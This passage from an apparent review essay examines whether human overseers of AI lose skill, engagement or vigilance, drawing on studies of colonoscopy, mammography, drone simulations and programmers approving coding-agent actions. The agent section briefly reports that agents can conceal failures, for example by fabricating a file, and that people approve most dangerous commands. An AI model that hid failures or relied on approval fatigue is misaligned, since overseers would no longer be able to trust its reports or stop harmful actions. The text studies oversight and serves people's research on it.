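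Budzyń and colleagues assume that regular use of AI leaves clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while AI was on, but they did not measure motivation, focus or responsibility themselves. If they are right, the decline would be closer to a loss of engagement than to a skill fading through disuse.

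The decline may also have had causes unrelated to skill or engagement. The number of colonoscopies at the four centres rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier endoscopists may have been more tired, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The analysis adjusted for patients' age and sex but not for workload. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

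Detection on the AI days was 25.3%, also lower than before the tool arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Tiredness or a change in patients could lower detection on both kinds of day. Careless searching could too, because the AI can only mark what the endoscopist points the camera at.

The decline was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the study and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, and the men's decline could be chance. The two centres that started with the highest rates had the largest declines. Unusually high rates tend to fall on their own (regression to the mean), and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the result. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) calls the finding a "signal" that suggests a hypothesis without confirming it. That seems right, although Sánchez's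 search missed the Norwegian study and found no other direct evidence.

### What the Norwegian study could have missed

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why their result differed. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. On average, the Norwegians' later unaided procedures took place four to six months after their procedures with AI, so any decline in their skill may have worn off. The Polish timing is more relevant to oversight, because most overseers keep working with the system they check.

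The experienced Norwegian endoscopists may also have paid too little attention to the AI to become dependent on it. Their detection rate did not improve while they used it (28.3% before and 26.7% with it), and some endoscopists in the study found its sound alerts disturbing.

Among the inexperienced endoscopists, detection rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was still 36.3% after they stopped using it. This apparent lasting gain almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for which endoscopist had performed each procedure. Three of the seven had started with below-average detection rates and performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

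That analysis did not adjust for changes in the patients. In the last phase, the inexperienced endoscopists' patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make finding a polyp more likely. These endoscopists were also still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI.

The two studies also counted different things. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 before AI to 0.063 after. The missed growths may therefore have been mostly minor, although advanced adenomas were too rare in the study to rule out a change in how often endoscopists found them. The Norwegian measure excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would have missed much of a decline in how often endoscopists found minor growths. Such a decline would also matter less to patients.

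The confidence intervals suggest that the Norwegian study could have missed a fall in detection of about five percentage points in either group, nearly as large as the six-point fall in Poland. For experienced endoscopists, the lowest odds ratio in the interval, 0.76, would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. For the inexperienced group, the lowest value would mean a fall from 31.9% to about 27%. Pedersen and colleagues had planned for 688 procedures per group in each phase, but the inexperienced group performed only 476 in the last one.

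*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), a Japanese study, is closer to the Polish design because its endoscopists kept using AI. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients continued to improve, while the others showed no clear change. This is some reassurance that AI use does not cause lasting deskilling, but *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, points out that it took place at a single centre and that the researchers included developers of the AI system.

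*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, notes that invasive cancers were more than twice as common among the findings without AI as among those with it. Endoscopists working without AI also found more adenomas larger than 5 mm. The letter suggests that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. The study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed in ways that the matching did not account for. Even if the letter is right, the problem occurs while endoscopists are using AI, since they did better without it.

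### Trainees who learned with AI

Experienced endoscopists learned to find polyps before AI arrived, but junior clinicians may not get the chance to develop their skills without it. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) argues that if AI always produces the first list of possible diagnoses, trainees do not practise making one and may then be unable to spot the flawed assumptions in the AI's list. The article compares this to learning to drive with the autopilot always on.

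The one direct comparison from colonoscopy, however, found higher detection rates among endoscopists who had trained with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six new endoscopists at a Polish centre, three trained with AI and three without. Training required at least 500 supervised procedures, and the analysis covered each endoscopist's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies afterwards. Those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile polyps, which are harder to spot (12.5% against 7.1%).

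These percentages are less precise than 6,000 patients would suggest, because the study compares only three doctors with three others. It did not assign the doctors to AI at random, they may have had different mentors, and there was no record of how well each had performed during training. One unusually good endoscopist could account for much of the difference.

Orzeszko and colleagues think the AI's false alarms may have helped, because trainees had to check each one and got into the habit of looking closely. The tool only marked a spot on the screen and left the trainee to decide what it was. Software that supplies a finished diagnosis leaves much less to practise, so the study does not resolve the worry raised in the BMJ article. Similarly, a recruit in a benefits office might learn a good deal from investigating each entry that the software flagged, but not from receiving only the final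 amount.

None of these studies tests for mis-skilling. Clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice from AI, for instance when reading mammograms, but that does not show that they would repeat the mistake when later working without it.

### Moral judgement as a skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that people can lose moral skills too. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, calls this moral deskilling and compares it with what happened to machinists and artisans when automation made their practical knowledge less valuable. Applied to overseers, the argument has four steps:

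1. Judging well depends on moral skills, such as noticing what a decision will do to someone, and people develop these skills through practice.
2. Technology can take over the situations in which people would have practised.
3. People who lose that practice may lose the skills, or never acquire them.
4. Without the skills, they cannot develop practical wisdom, the ability to judge well when rules are not enough.

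Vallor's own examples are automated weapons, new media and social robots. Charles Ess, who writes on the ethics of technology, similarly thinks that AI is undermining people's opportunities to acquire and practise virtues.

Before her office used the software, a benefits official might have read a claimant's letter, decided whether illness excused a missed appointment and explained a refusal in person. Sometimes she would have found out that she had been too harsh. If her job is now to sign what the software has calculated, she no longer does any of this, and a new recruit to the same job will never have done it.

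However, practice may improve moral judgement less than it improves the ability to find polyps. An endoscopist can learn from a laboratory whether a growth was an adenoma, but an official seldom learns whether a refusal was fair. Years of deciding cases may have made some officials harsher rather than wiser. People also practise moral judgement with their families and friends, whereas endoscopists look for polyps only at work. An official may therefore remain thoughtful in general but lose a more specific understanding, such as what one missed payment does to a family already in debt.

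*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes a hopeful possibility in which doctors leave gathering and summarising data to AI and concentrate on complex decisions and on talking to patients. Vallor also thinks technology could improve moral skills, but did not believe in 2014 that market and cultural forces were pushing in that direction.

Automating easy cases gives people more time for difficult ones only if employers let them use the time that way. An insurer that saves five minutes on each claim can let its reviewers phone patients about difficult cases, or give them more claims. People may also need easy cases to learn how to handle hard ones. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) describes how clinicians build expertise by working through increasingly difficult cases under supervision. If software decides all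 the simple claims, a new reviewer's first decision may be one that her most experienced colleague would find difficult.

Nobody appears to have measured moral deskilling in people who oversee AI. Researchers could test for it by giving officials files in which a lawful decision would cause obvious and avoidable hardship, and recording whether the officials noticed. They could repeat the test after the officials had spent a year signing automated decisions, and compare their results with those of colleagues who still decided cases themselves. They would also have to ask each official what should happen, because someone who notices the hardship and signs anyway has not lost the skill. For example, the Robodebt employee who gave up questioning wrong decisions could still recognise them but was no longer ready to act.

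### When a lost skill no longer matters

People no longer need many skills that their predecessors worked hard to learn. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery did not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. He says that fifteen or twenty years later they no longer need to, because surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

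van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, make a similar point. They prefer the term "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who can rely on AI to spot polyps may spend less effort on that and more on inspecting the whole bowel and deciding which growths matter. They do not think this is harmful in itself, and compare it to the use of calculators and autopilots. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre put the case more bluntly: "who cares if more cancer is identified".

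A decline in doctors' unaided skill may well be worth accepting if they find more cancers with AI. But the AI has to be available, and the improvement was not clear in Poland, where detection with AI was no higher than it had been before the tool was introduced.

The argument is weaker still where people need the old skill to check the machine. Chehade's younger colleagues could do without open surgery because newer methods solved the problems that had once required it. But an overseer is there to catch the errors the AI misses. The same expert acknowledged that a biased AI could make mistakes "at a massive scale if left unsupervised". Van de Sande and colleagues also make an exception for the skills people need when automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

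Checking an AI's output sometimes requires only part of the skill. An endoscopist can reject a false alarm just by looking at the marked spot and recognising normal tissue. But to find a polyp that the AI has missed, she has to search the bowel as if the AI were not there, and this ability may have declined in Poland. Similarly, an official who can no longer calculate a payment might still notice an absurd total, but would probably miss a plausible total that was wrong by a third.

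If the software is so reliable that its overseers no longer need the skill, their review of its calculations probably adds little, and the employer should not present it as a safeguard. If the review does matter, the employer has to preserve the skill. Better software makes it easier to argue that overseers no longer need the skill for calculations or finding polyps. It does less to support that argument for moral judgement, because software can apply a cruel rule perfectly, and someone still has to be able to notice that the rule is cruel.

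## Whether disengaged overseers miss more errors

The safety case against nominal oversight depends on the last of the five premises, that overseers who are detached, distressed, morally injured or out of practice catch fewer of the system's errors. Many experiments show people accepting bad advice from an AI, but it is much less clear why, or whether people who have stopped caring do it more.

### Twenty errors in a thousand files

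Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a benefits official reviews 1,000 of the software's decisions in an eight-hour day, which leaves about 29 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. The software is wrong in 2% of cases, so 20 of the decisions are errors. If she approves everything without looking, 98% of the decisions she approves are correct.

Of two officials who do look, one might catch 70% of the 20 errors, correcting 14 and missing 6, while the other catches 30%, correcting 6 and missing 14. That makes a large difference to claimants, but few managers would notice it in the officials' rates of agreement with the software. If neither official ever rejects a correct decision, the careful one agrees 98.6% of the time and the careless one 99.4%.

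The two agreement rates could even be identical. If the careless official also rejects eight correct decisions, each official has rejected 14 files. The careful official has left 6 decisions wrong and the careless one 22, which is two more than if she had approved everything.

To tell them apart, the manager has to know which decisions were wrong. Rechecking a random sample of 100 files would turn up about two errors, far too few to compare overseers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, and counting how many the overseer catches. They also suggest tracking whether review times shrink while approvals stay constant, and whether an overseer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise.

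They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff rather than support them. Measures like these also tend to become less accurate once people know they are being judged by them (Goodhart's law). An official who knew that her manager tracked review times could leave every file open for 29 seconds without reading it. Tests that use planted errors are harder to game, and the best experiments on overseers use a similar method.

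### Doctors with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gave 48 participants an AI that got steadily worse. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with the AI offering its own classification. The researchers had told them the AI was 96% accurate in its developers' tests. It correctly classified 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In that final block, the on-screen image of the sound also didn't match what participants heard, which was another clue that something was wrong.

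Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of them (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline. With only two possible answers, someone who notices that an AI is always wrong can answer correctly every time by choosing the opposite. Participants still agreed with the AI on 42% of the last ten recordings.

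In a procedure called cognitive forcing, half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. In the last block these participants scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. With 24 people in each group, the size of that gap is uncertain, but there is no sign of the benefit the researchers expected.

The cognitive-forcing group's accuracy before seeing the AI's answer did not fall significantly over the 40 recordings, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the decline. Their confidence in these first answers did fall, however, and they abandoned some correct ones after seeing the AI's answer. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led participants to question their own judgement instead of the machine. This doesn't look much like indifference, since people who had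 stopped caring would have little reason to doubt themselves.

Oversight can also fail when the AI is working well. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight succeeds if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants scored 81% with an AI that was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better by approving everything. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The fifth premise covers only missed errors, but overruling correct advice can do as much damage.

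The heart-sound experiment took place in a quiet room, with no patients and few distractions. Real malfunctions may be subtler than a drop to 0%, and they would probably be harder to notice on a busy ward. But nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, and more experienced doctors might have trusted what they heard.

### How much experience protects radiologists

Mammography offers a better look at experience. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the standard categories that describe how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each image. In the main set of 40, the researchers had made 12 of its suggestions wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

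| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. These figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't measure how the same radiologists would have done with no suggestion. A wrong category doesn't always mean a missed cancer, because neighbouring categories can lead to similar care.

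Experience gave more protection in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for bulges in blood vessels on brain scans, with and without AI. The AI raised false alarms on some scans. Inexperienced readers correctly rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. With so few readers, one or two unusually sceptical people could account for that result.

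In these studies, people who knew less were easier to mislead, which supports the part of the premise about skill. This is not direct evidence about deskilling, because a trainee who has yet to learn something differs from a veteran who is out of practice. The colonoscopy studies did examine deskilling, but they measured how well endoscopists worked without AI, not how well they caught its mistakes. Knowing about AI's weaknesses may not be enough to keep people from following bad advice. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong recommendations.

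### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, came closest to checking whether participants cared about the outcome. Participants played drone operators. In each round they saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

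The robot's opinions were random. It had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. In the first experiment, 135 students met the robot in a laboratory, and in the second, 423 people met a version of it online. When it disagreed with them, participants changed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their first answers had been right 72.1% of the time in the laboratory and 65.0% online, but after a disagreement their final answers were right only 53.8% and 41.3% of the time. They changed their decisions about firing the missile at similar rates.

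The robot disagreed with participants in only half of the rounds, so the loss of accuracy over the whole task was roughly half the loss in those rounds. Deferring to the robot was also somewhat reasonable. Participants were not told whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing, and they mostly deferred when they were unsure. In the first experiment, people who changed their answer had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs.

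Participants seem to have taken the task seriously. The researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike does. Participants were less willing to abandon a judgement that a building held civilians than one that it held enemies, which suggests they were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. They followed the robot more often if they thought it was intelligent. Online, they rated its ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that misplaced trust in the robot's competence explains at least part of the result.

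People can evidently care about possible victims and still defer to worthless advice, so a missed error is poor evidence that an overseer has become indifferent. The study cannot show whether indifferent people would have done worse, because the researchers encouraged everyone to care and excluded online participants who said they had not taken the task seriously.

The one hint that the premise might be right is that participants were harder to sway from a judgement of "civilian". If this was because they were concerned about killing, an overseer who had lost that concern might be easier to sway. But participants may have had other reasons for preferring that answer, and the experiment did not compare people with more and less concern.

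### Trust, attention or indifference

None of these studies measured moral engagement. Schlicker and colleagues asked about trust and confidence, Dratsch and colleagues compared levels of experience, and Holbrook and colleagues asked how seriously people took a game. An overseer may approve an error because she trusts the software, lacks the time or energy to check, or doesn't much care what happens to the claimant, and the record looks the same in each case.

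Dratsch's team planned to use eye tracking to study how radiologists make decisions with AI, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023). Eye tracking could help distinguish trust from inattention by showing whether a radiologist who accepted a wrong suggestion had looked at the suspicious area, though it would not show whether she was thinking about the patient.

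Evidence about distress is even thinner, and it points the other way. In Clej and colleagues' Romanian survey, more distressed nurses had stronger intentions to override AI alerts, although nobody checked whether the alerts were right. Distress might make people reject more correct advice as well as more errors, as the careless official did with her eight good files. Feeling less responsible doesn't always go with worse decisions either. In Faas and colleagues' drone experiment, the participants who felt least responsible were also the most accurate, but only because the AI had left them a single action, the correct one. Nobody appears to have tested whether overseers with moral injury catch fewer errors.

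A benefits office could tell the explanations apart by using test files that affect no claimant's payment. Researchers would plant two kinds of error that were equally hard to spot. Some would be harmless, such as a wrong reference date that didn't change the payment. Others would, in a real case, wrongly stop the income of someone whose file mentioned a sick child. An official who was tired or trusted the software too much should miss both kinds more often. A morally disengaged official should lose whatever extra alertness people normally have for mistakes that hurt someone.

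The researchers could then change one thing at a time, telling some officials the software's true error rate, giving others more time (two minutes per file), and showing a third group what had happened to claimants after earlier decisions. If knowing the error rate helped most, the problem was probably trust in the software, and if extra time helped most, it was probably attention. If learning about claimants helped, and mainly with the harmful errors, that would be the clearest sign so far that moral disengagement causes overseers to miss errors. The researchers would also need to ask officials about each planted error afterwards, in case they had noticed it and signed anyway.

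This would show why officials miss errors, but not whether a nominal role was the underlying cause. To test that, researchers could give the same files to officials who had just spent several weeks without the power to change anything and to colleagues who had kept it. They would have to assign the officials at random, since people who care less may be more willing to stay in a powerless job.

### More cancers found with less reading

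A Swedish trial counts against any general claim that working with AI makes people miss more. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read only those with the highest scores.

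Sánchez reports that radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and had 44% less reading to do. Radiologists in both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the higher detection rate did not come from raising more false alarms. Cancers found between screening rounds, some of which the radiologists may have missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

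The results of MASAI and the mammography experiment are compatible. Dratsch and colleagues made their AI wrong on 12 of 40 images, and a screening programme would be unlikely to use software with that error rate. Radiologists who rely too heavily on a more accurate system may gain more from its correct suggestions than they lose from its mistakes. The Swedish programme also reserved its second reader for the mammograms most likely to show cancer, which is a better use of attention than having two people read every mammogram.

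The trial did not test the fifth premise. Its radiologists read the images themselves and could recall a woman for more tests, so they were not nominal overseers. Nobody measured how engaged they were, and they might have found still more cancers if they had been more engaged. But MASAI complicates the argument by raising the possibility that a bored radiologist with good software finds more cancers than a devoted one without it. A hospital would then have a reason to worry more about the software than about the radiologist's state of mind, except when it comes to harms that the software was never designed to detect.

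### Programmers who approve an agent's actions

Mitchell and colleagues think oversight is harder when the AI is an agent, because the user has to follow a fast stream of plans, commands and intermediate results instead of judging one answer. They cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, or assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite evidence that agents can conceal failures, for instance by fabricating a file. A programmer who relies on the agent's report would miss those failures.

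The most direct test of people approving an AI agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace most of the coding agent's requests for permission, and supported the change with an experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

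Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. That fits approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The automated check missed only six of the commands that the testers refused. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, a gain of less than one percentage point. If real programmers did no better, asking them to approve each action would add almost nothing to the automated check.

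Programmers working on their own projects might well do better, since the testers would have lost nothing if a command had deleted everything. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, but they did not know that the evaluation concerned dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their mode, however, so the sessions may have differed in other ways.

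An overseer who approves a bad command may still catch the error later. Data & Society (2026), drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes three practices in overseeing agents: setting the task and permissions in advance, watching the work as it happens, and reconstructing afterwards what the agent did. A programmer who approves everything may still find the mistake when she reads the code the next day. That is soon enough to fix a bug in a draft, but too late to stop a command that wipes a database.

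Other figures from Anthropic suggest that programmers are paying attention selectively rather than disengaging altogether. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to carry out individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of the individual requests were probably harmless, and users may reject a plan only because they had something else in mind. Even so, users seem to look carefully at a plan they can understand and have an opinion about, then click through a long series of routine commands.

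Experienced users let the agent run without approvals more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupted in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work) and experienced users in about 9%. The company takes this as a sign of active monitoring. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, which partly supports that interpretation. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

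The increase in interruptions may also have simpler explanations. People who no longer approve each action have more occasion to interrupt, and the users who remain after hundreds of sessions may always have been more attentive than those who gave up. Whatever the cause, the interruption rate, like the benefits official's agreement rate, measures how often people step in rather than how many errors they miss.

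*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent data from almost 18,000 sessions that open-source programmers agreed to share. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back after it had finished by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all of the code, so even people who had handed over the programming were not passive. However, the volunteers were early adopters and may have been unusually attentive. An AI model also sorted their messages into categories, and it will have made some mistakes.

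Baumann and colleagues also used an automated scanner to look for security flaws in code that the same programmers had accepted into their projects. It found 0.12 new flaws per 1,000 lines where people had written all the code, and 0.47 where the agent had written more than 99% of it. A programmer can see at once that a button doesn't work, but a security flaw may cause no trouble until somebody exploits it, so programmers can correct visible faults frequently and still miss security flaws.

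In those sessions programmers also kept 65.0% of what the agent had written, compared with 55.9% when they shared the work. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean better code or less scrutiny. The difference in security flaws is just as hard to interpret. Programmers may hand over different kinds of project from those they write themselves. Agents may also produce more flaws than people do, in which case an equally careful review would still leave more behind.

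## Changing the overseer's job or removing it

An employer whose overseers approve almost everything can redesign their job, or abolish it and let the software run without them. Researchers have proposed many redesigns but tested very few. Mitchell and colleagues give the longest list, drawn mainly from research on automation and interface design, and expect employers to need several measures at once. How much a measure helps depends on which of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions it would restore, since a longer break does little for an overseer who lacks power.

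### More time and regular practice

Giving overseers fewer cases restores self-control. It also improves epistemic access, because an official can't spot a problem in a file she doesn't have time to open.

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was likely to award undeserved points, or to concentrate on borderline answers. Overseers might therefore get some of the benefit of a smaller caseload if they could choose which cases to read closely. But the researchers were exploring what overseers need, and did not compare how many errors overseers catch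 under different workloads.

Overseers of AI agents could also receive fewer approval requests. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who have to verify too many small steps may start approving them without proper checks. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which is consistent with this warning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews all the changes together. This takes less of the reviewer's attention, but the review may come too late to stop a harmful command, so risky actions would still need approval first.

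Giving overseers more time usually requires more staff, and employers are tempted to save money. Devitt recounts that Uber had two people in each of its self-driving test cars until 2017, one to drive and one to look out for hazards. It cut the number to one a year before the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. The driver had nobody to talk to and was on her phone before the collision. A colleague might well have noticed that she was not watching the road, though a single case cannot show that a second person would have prevented the death.

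Regular work without AI should preserve the skill that epistemic access depends on. Mitchell and colleagues propose unaided exercises and rotation between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. This may not be enough, because endoscopists in the Polish colonoscopy study did hundreds of unaided procedures after the AI arrived and still found fewer adenomas in them than before. Unaided practice on real cases can also harm the people involved. If AI helps radiologists find cancers, a woman screened on a day without it may have a cancer missed.

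Old cases with known answers avoid that problem if they include difficult ones. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* argues that automation weakens practical judgement when it takes hard, context-sensitive cases away from operators. A benefits official should therefore practise deciding whether illness excuses a missed appointment, as well as recalculating payments.

### The power to stop, and a real choice

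Letting overseers stop the system without penalty restores their causal power. It also supports fitting intentions, because they no longer have to choose between protecting claimants and protecting themselves. The evidence for this is indirect. In Caspar and colleagues' second experiment, participants felt much more responsible when they could ignore an instruction than when they had to follow it. Drawing on research for an Australian workplace safety regulator, Devitt writes that people in demanding jobs suffer less strain if they control the timing, order and speed of their work.

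Stopping a system can also do harm. If an official halts all decisions because she suspects an error, people who urgently need their first payment will have to wait. An office could reduce this harm by letting her suspend cuts while payments continue. Real authority to stop the system should reduce the distress of being overruled, but it may increase guilt after a mistake, because an official who hesitated while wrongful cuts went out has more reason to reproach herself than one who had no way to stop them.

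Leaving overseers a real choice also restores their power to affect outcomes, but designers can easily make overseers feel they have that power without giving it to them. In Faas and colleagues' drone experiment, pseudo-choices seemed to be enough to make people feel responsible. An employer that added pseudo-choices to the screen might expose its overseers to guilt without helping any claimant.

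*AllotNet* (2026) describes a system for allocating humanitarian aid that would give the people overseeing it more substantial choices. The software ranks cases and builds a queue for review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own." A person judges the cases, sets the weights behind the ranking, and can ask why the system ranked someone as it did. Setting the weights gives that person influence over cases they never read. The developers validated the system on a synthetic population, so they have not shown how aid workers would cope with the role. A person who handled only cases that might be refused could find the job miserable despite having real power.

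### Protecting objectors and sharing blame

Overseers who expect to be punished for objecting have a reason to let errors through, so protecting objectors supports fitting intentions. The Romanian nurses' answers about psychological safety suggest that this protection also matters for distress, although the survey could not establish cause.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* borrows the philosopher Maureen Sie's distinction between failures of competence, culpable violations of a rule and reasonable disagreements about the rule itself. Suppose an official refuses to sign a lawful cut that would leave a sick claimant without food. If her manager records this as an error, he may send her for retraining when he should be questioning the rule. The report also recommends that records include the reasons available to the operator at the time, to protect her from being judged by facts that emerged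 later.

Someone has to read and answer the objections, some of which will be wrong. An office that never punished objectors but also never answered them would still leave its staff distressed. The Centrelink employees who objected to Robodebt needed managers to stop threatening people and also to correct the debts.

Mitchell and colleagues would also remove output targets and separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when the AI's work is approved. Separation is practical at a large insurer but harder for a programmer who uses an agent to finish her own project, because she would need a colleague to review its actions.

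Sharing blame with developers and employers does not by itself restore any of the four conditions, but it is fairer when those organisations had more control than the overseer, and it gives them a reason to improve the system. Devitt cites the American bombing of a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The military disciplined 12 of the 16 personnel involved, but in Devitt's account nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the human and technical systems that led to the attack. The 12 did include a general, so the blame was not confined to the aircrew.

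In the experiment about a fatal triage error, participants who blamed the hospital more did not blame the nurse less. If the same is true of other overseers, an official might need an explicit assurance about which errors she will not have to answer for. The agreement would also have to state who is responsible for those errors, so that nobody assumes someone else is.

### Showing overseers the consequences

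Devitt proposes dividing disturbing material among operators, so that the team together would witness the whole operation. Sharing the exposure protects self-control, since a traumatised overseer may be unable to concentrate or stay in the job. Team members would then talk about what they had seen, which Devitt says is known to help people recover from post-traumatic stress. The proposal comes from content moderation, and Devitt offers no trial of it with overseers.

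Dividing the material among several people limits what each of them can know. An operator who sees only a few seconds of an attack may miss the pattern that would have led her to object, and may also feel that everyone else is responsible for the outcome. A team leader who reviewed the complete record could catch the pattern, but would then be exposed to the material the others had been spared.

Employers who want overseers to care are tempted to do the opposite and make consequences more vivid. Bandura's work gives them good reason to, but the drone surveys suggest caution. The same photograph or letter could make one official more careful and give another nightmares, or do both to the same person.

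The danger is probably greatest for people who can see suffering but can't do anything about it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes drone-swarm interfaces that show operators people's biological data up close but give them no direct way to care for those people.

An employer should therefore give overseers the power to act before showing them the consequences in vivid detail. A claimant's letter gives a benefits official a reason to restore a payment if she has the power to do so, but otherwise it mainly leaves her with a distressing memory. Having that power does not remove the risk of distress, since drone crews who could refuse a strike still reacted badly to accidental deaths. But a benefits official needs less detail than a drone crew receives. For example, she may need to know that a family lost its home, but not to watch the eviction.

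Researchers could test this by randomly assigning officials real or nominal power over a set of files, and randomly showing them either an account of each claimant's life or only a reference number. They would measure missed errors immediately and guilt or shame some months later. If the accounts helped only officials with real power catch more errors but increased distress in both groups, employers would have no reason to show them to officials with nominal power.

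### Three pilot studies of moral exercises

Training might strengthen fitting intentions and the ability to notice what is morally at stake. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, tried a method adapted from how early monastic communities made decisions together. Participants think about an AI application alone, write down its risks and possible remedies, and choose the ones they consider most important. They then sit in a circle and read their choices aloud without comment while everyone else takes notes. Each person picks one of someone else's recommendations. In the full version, small groups then discuss and rank the recommendations.

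Crafa and Scantamburlo held three pilots between July and December 2024:

| Participants | Length | AI application discussed |
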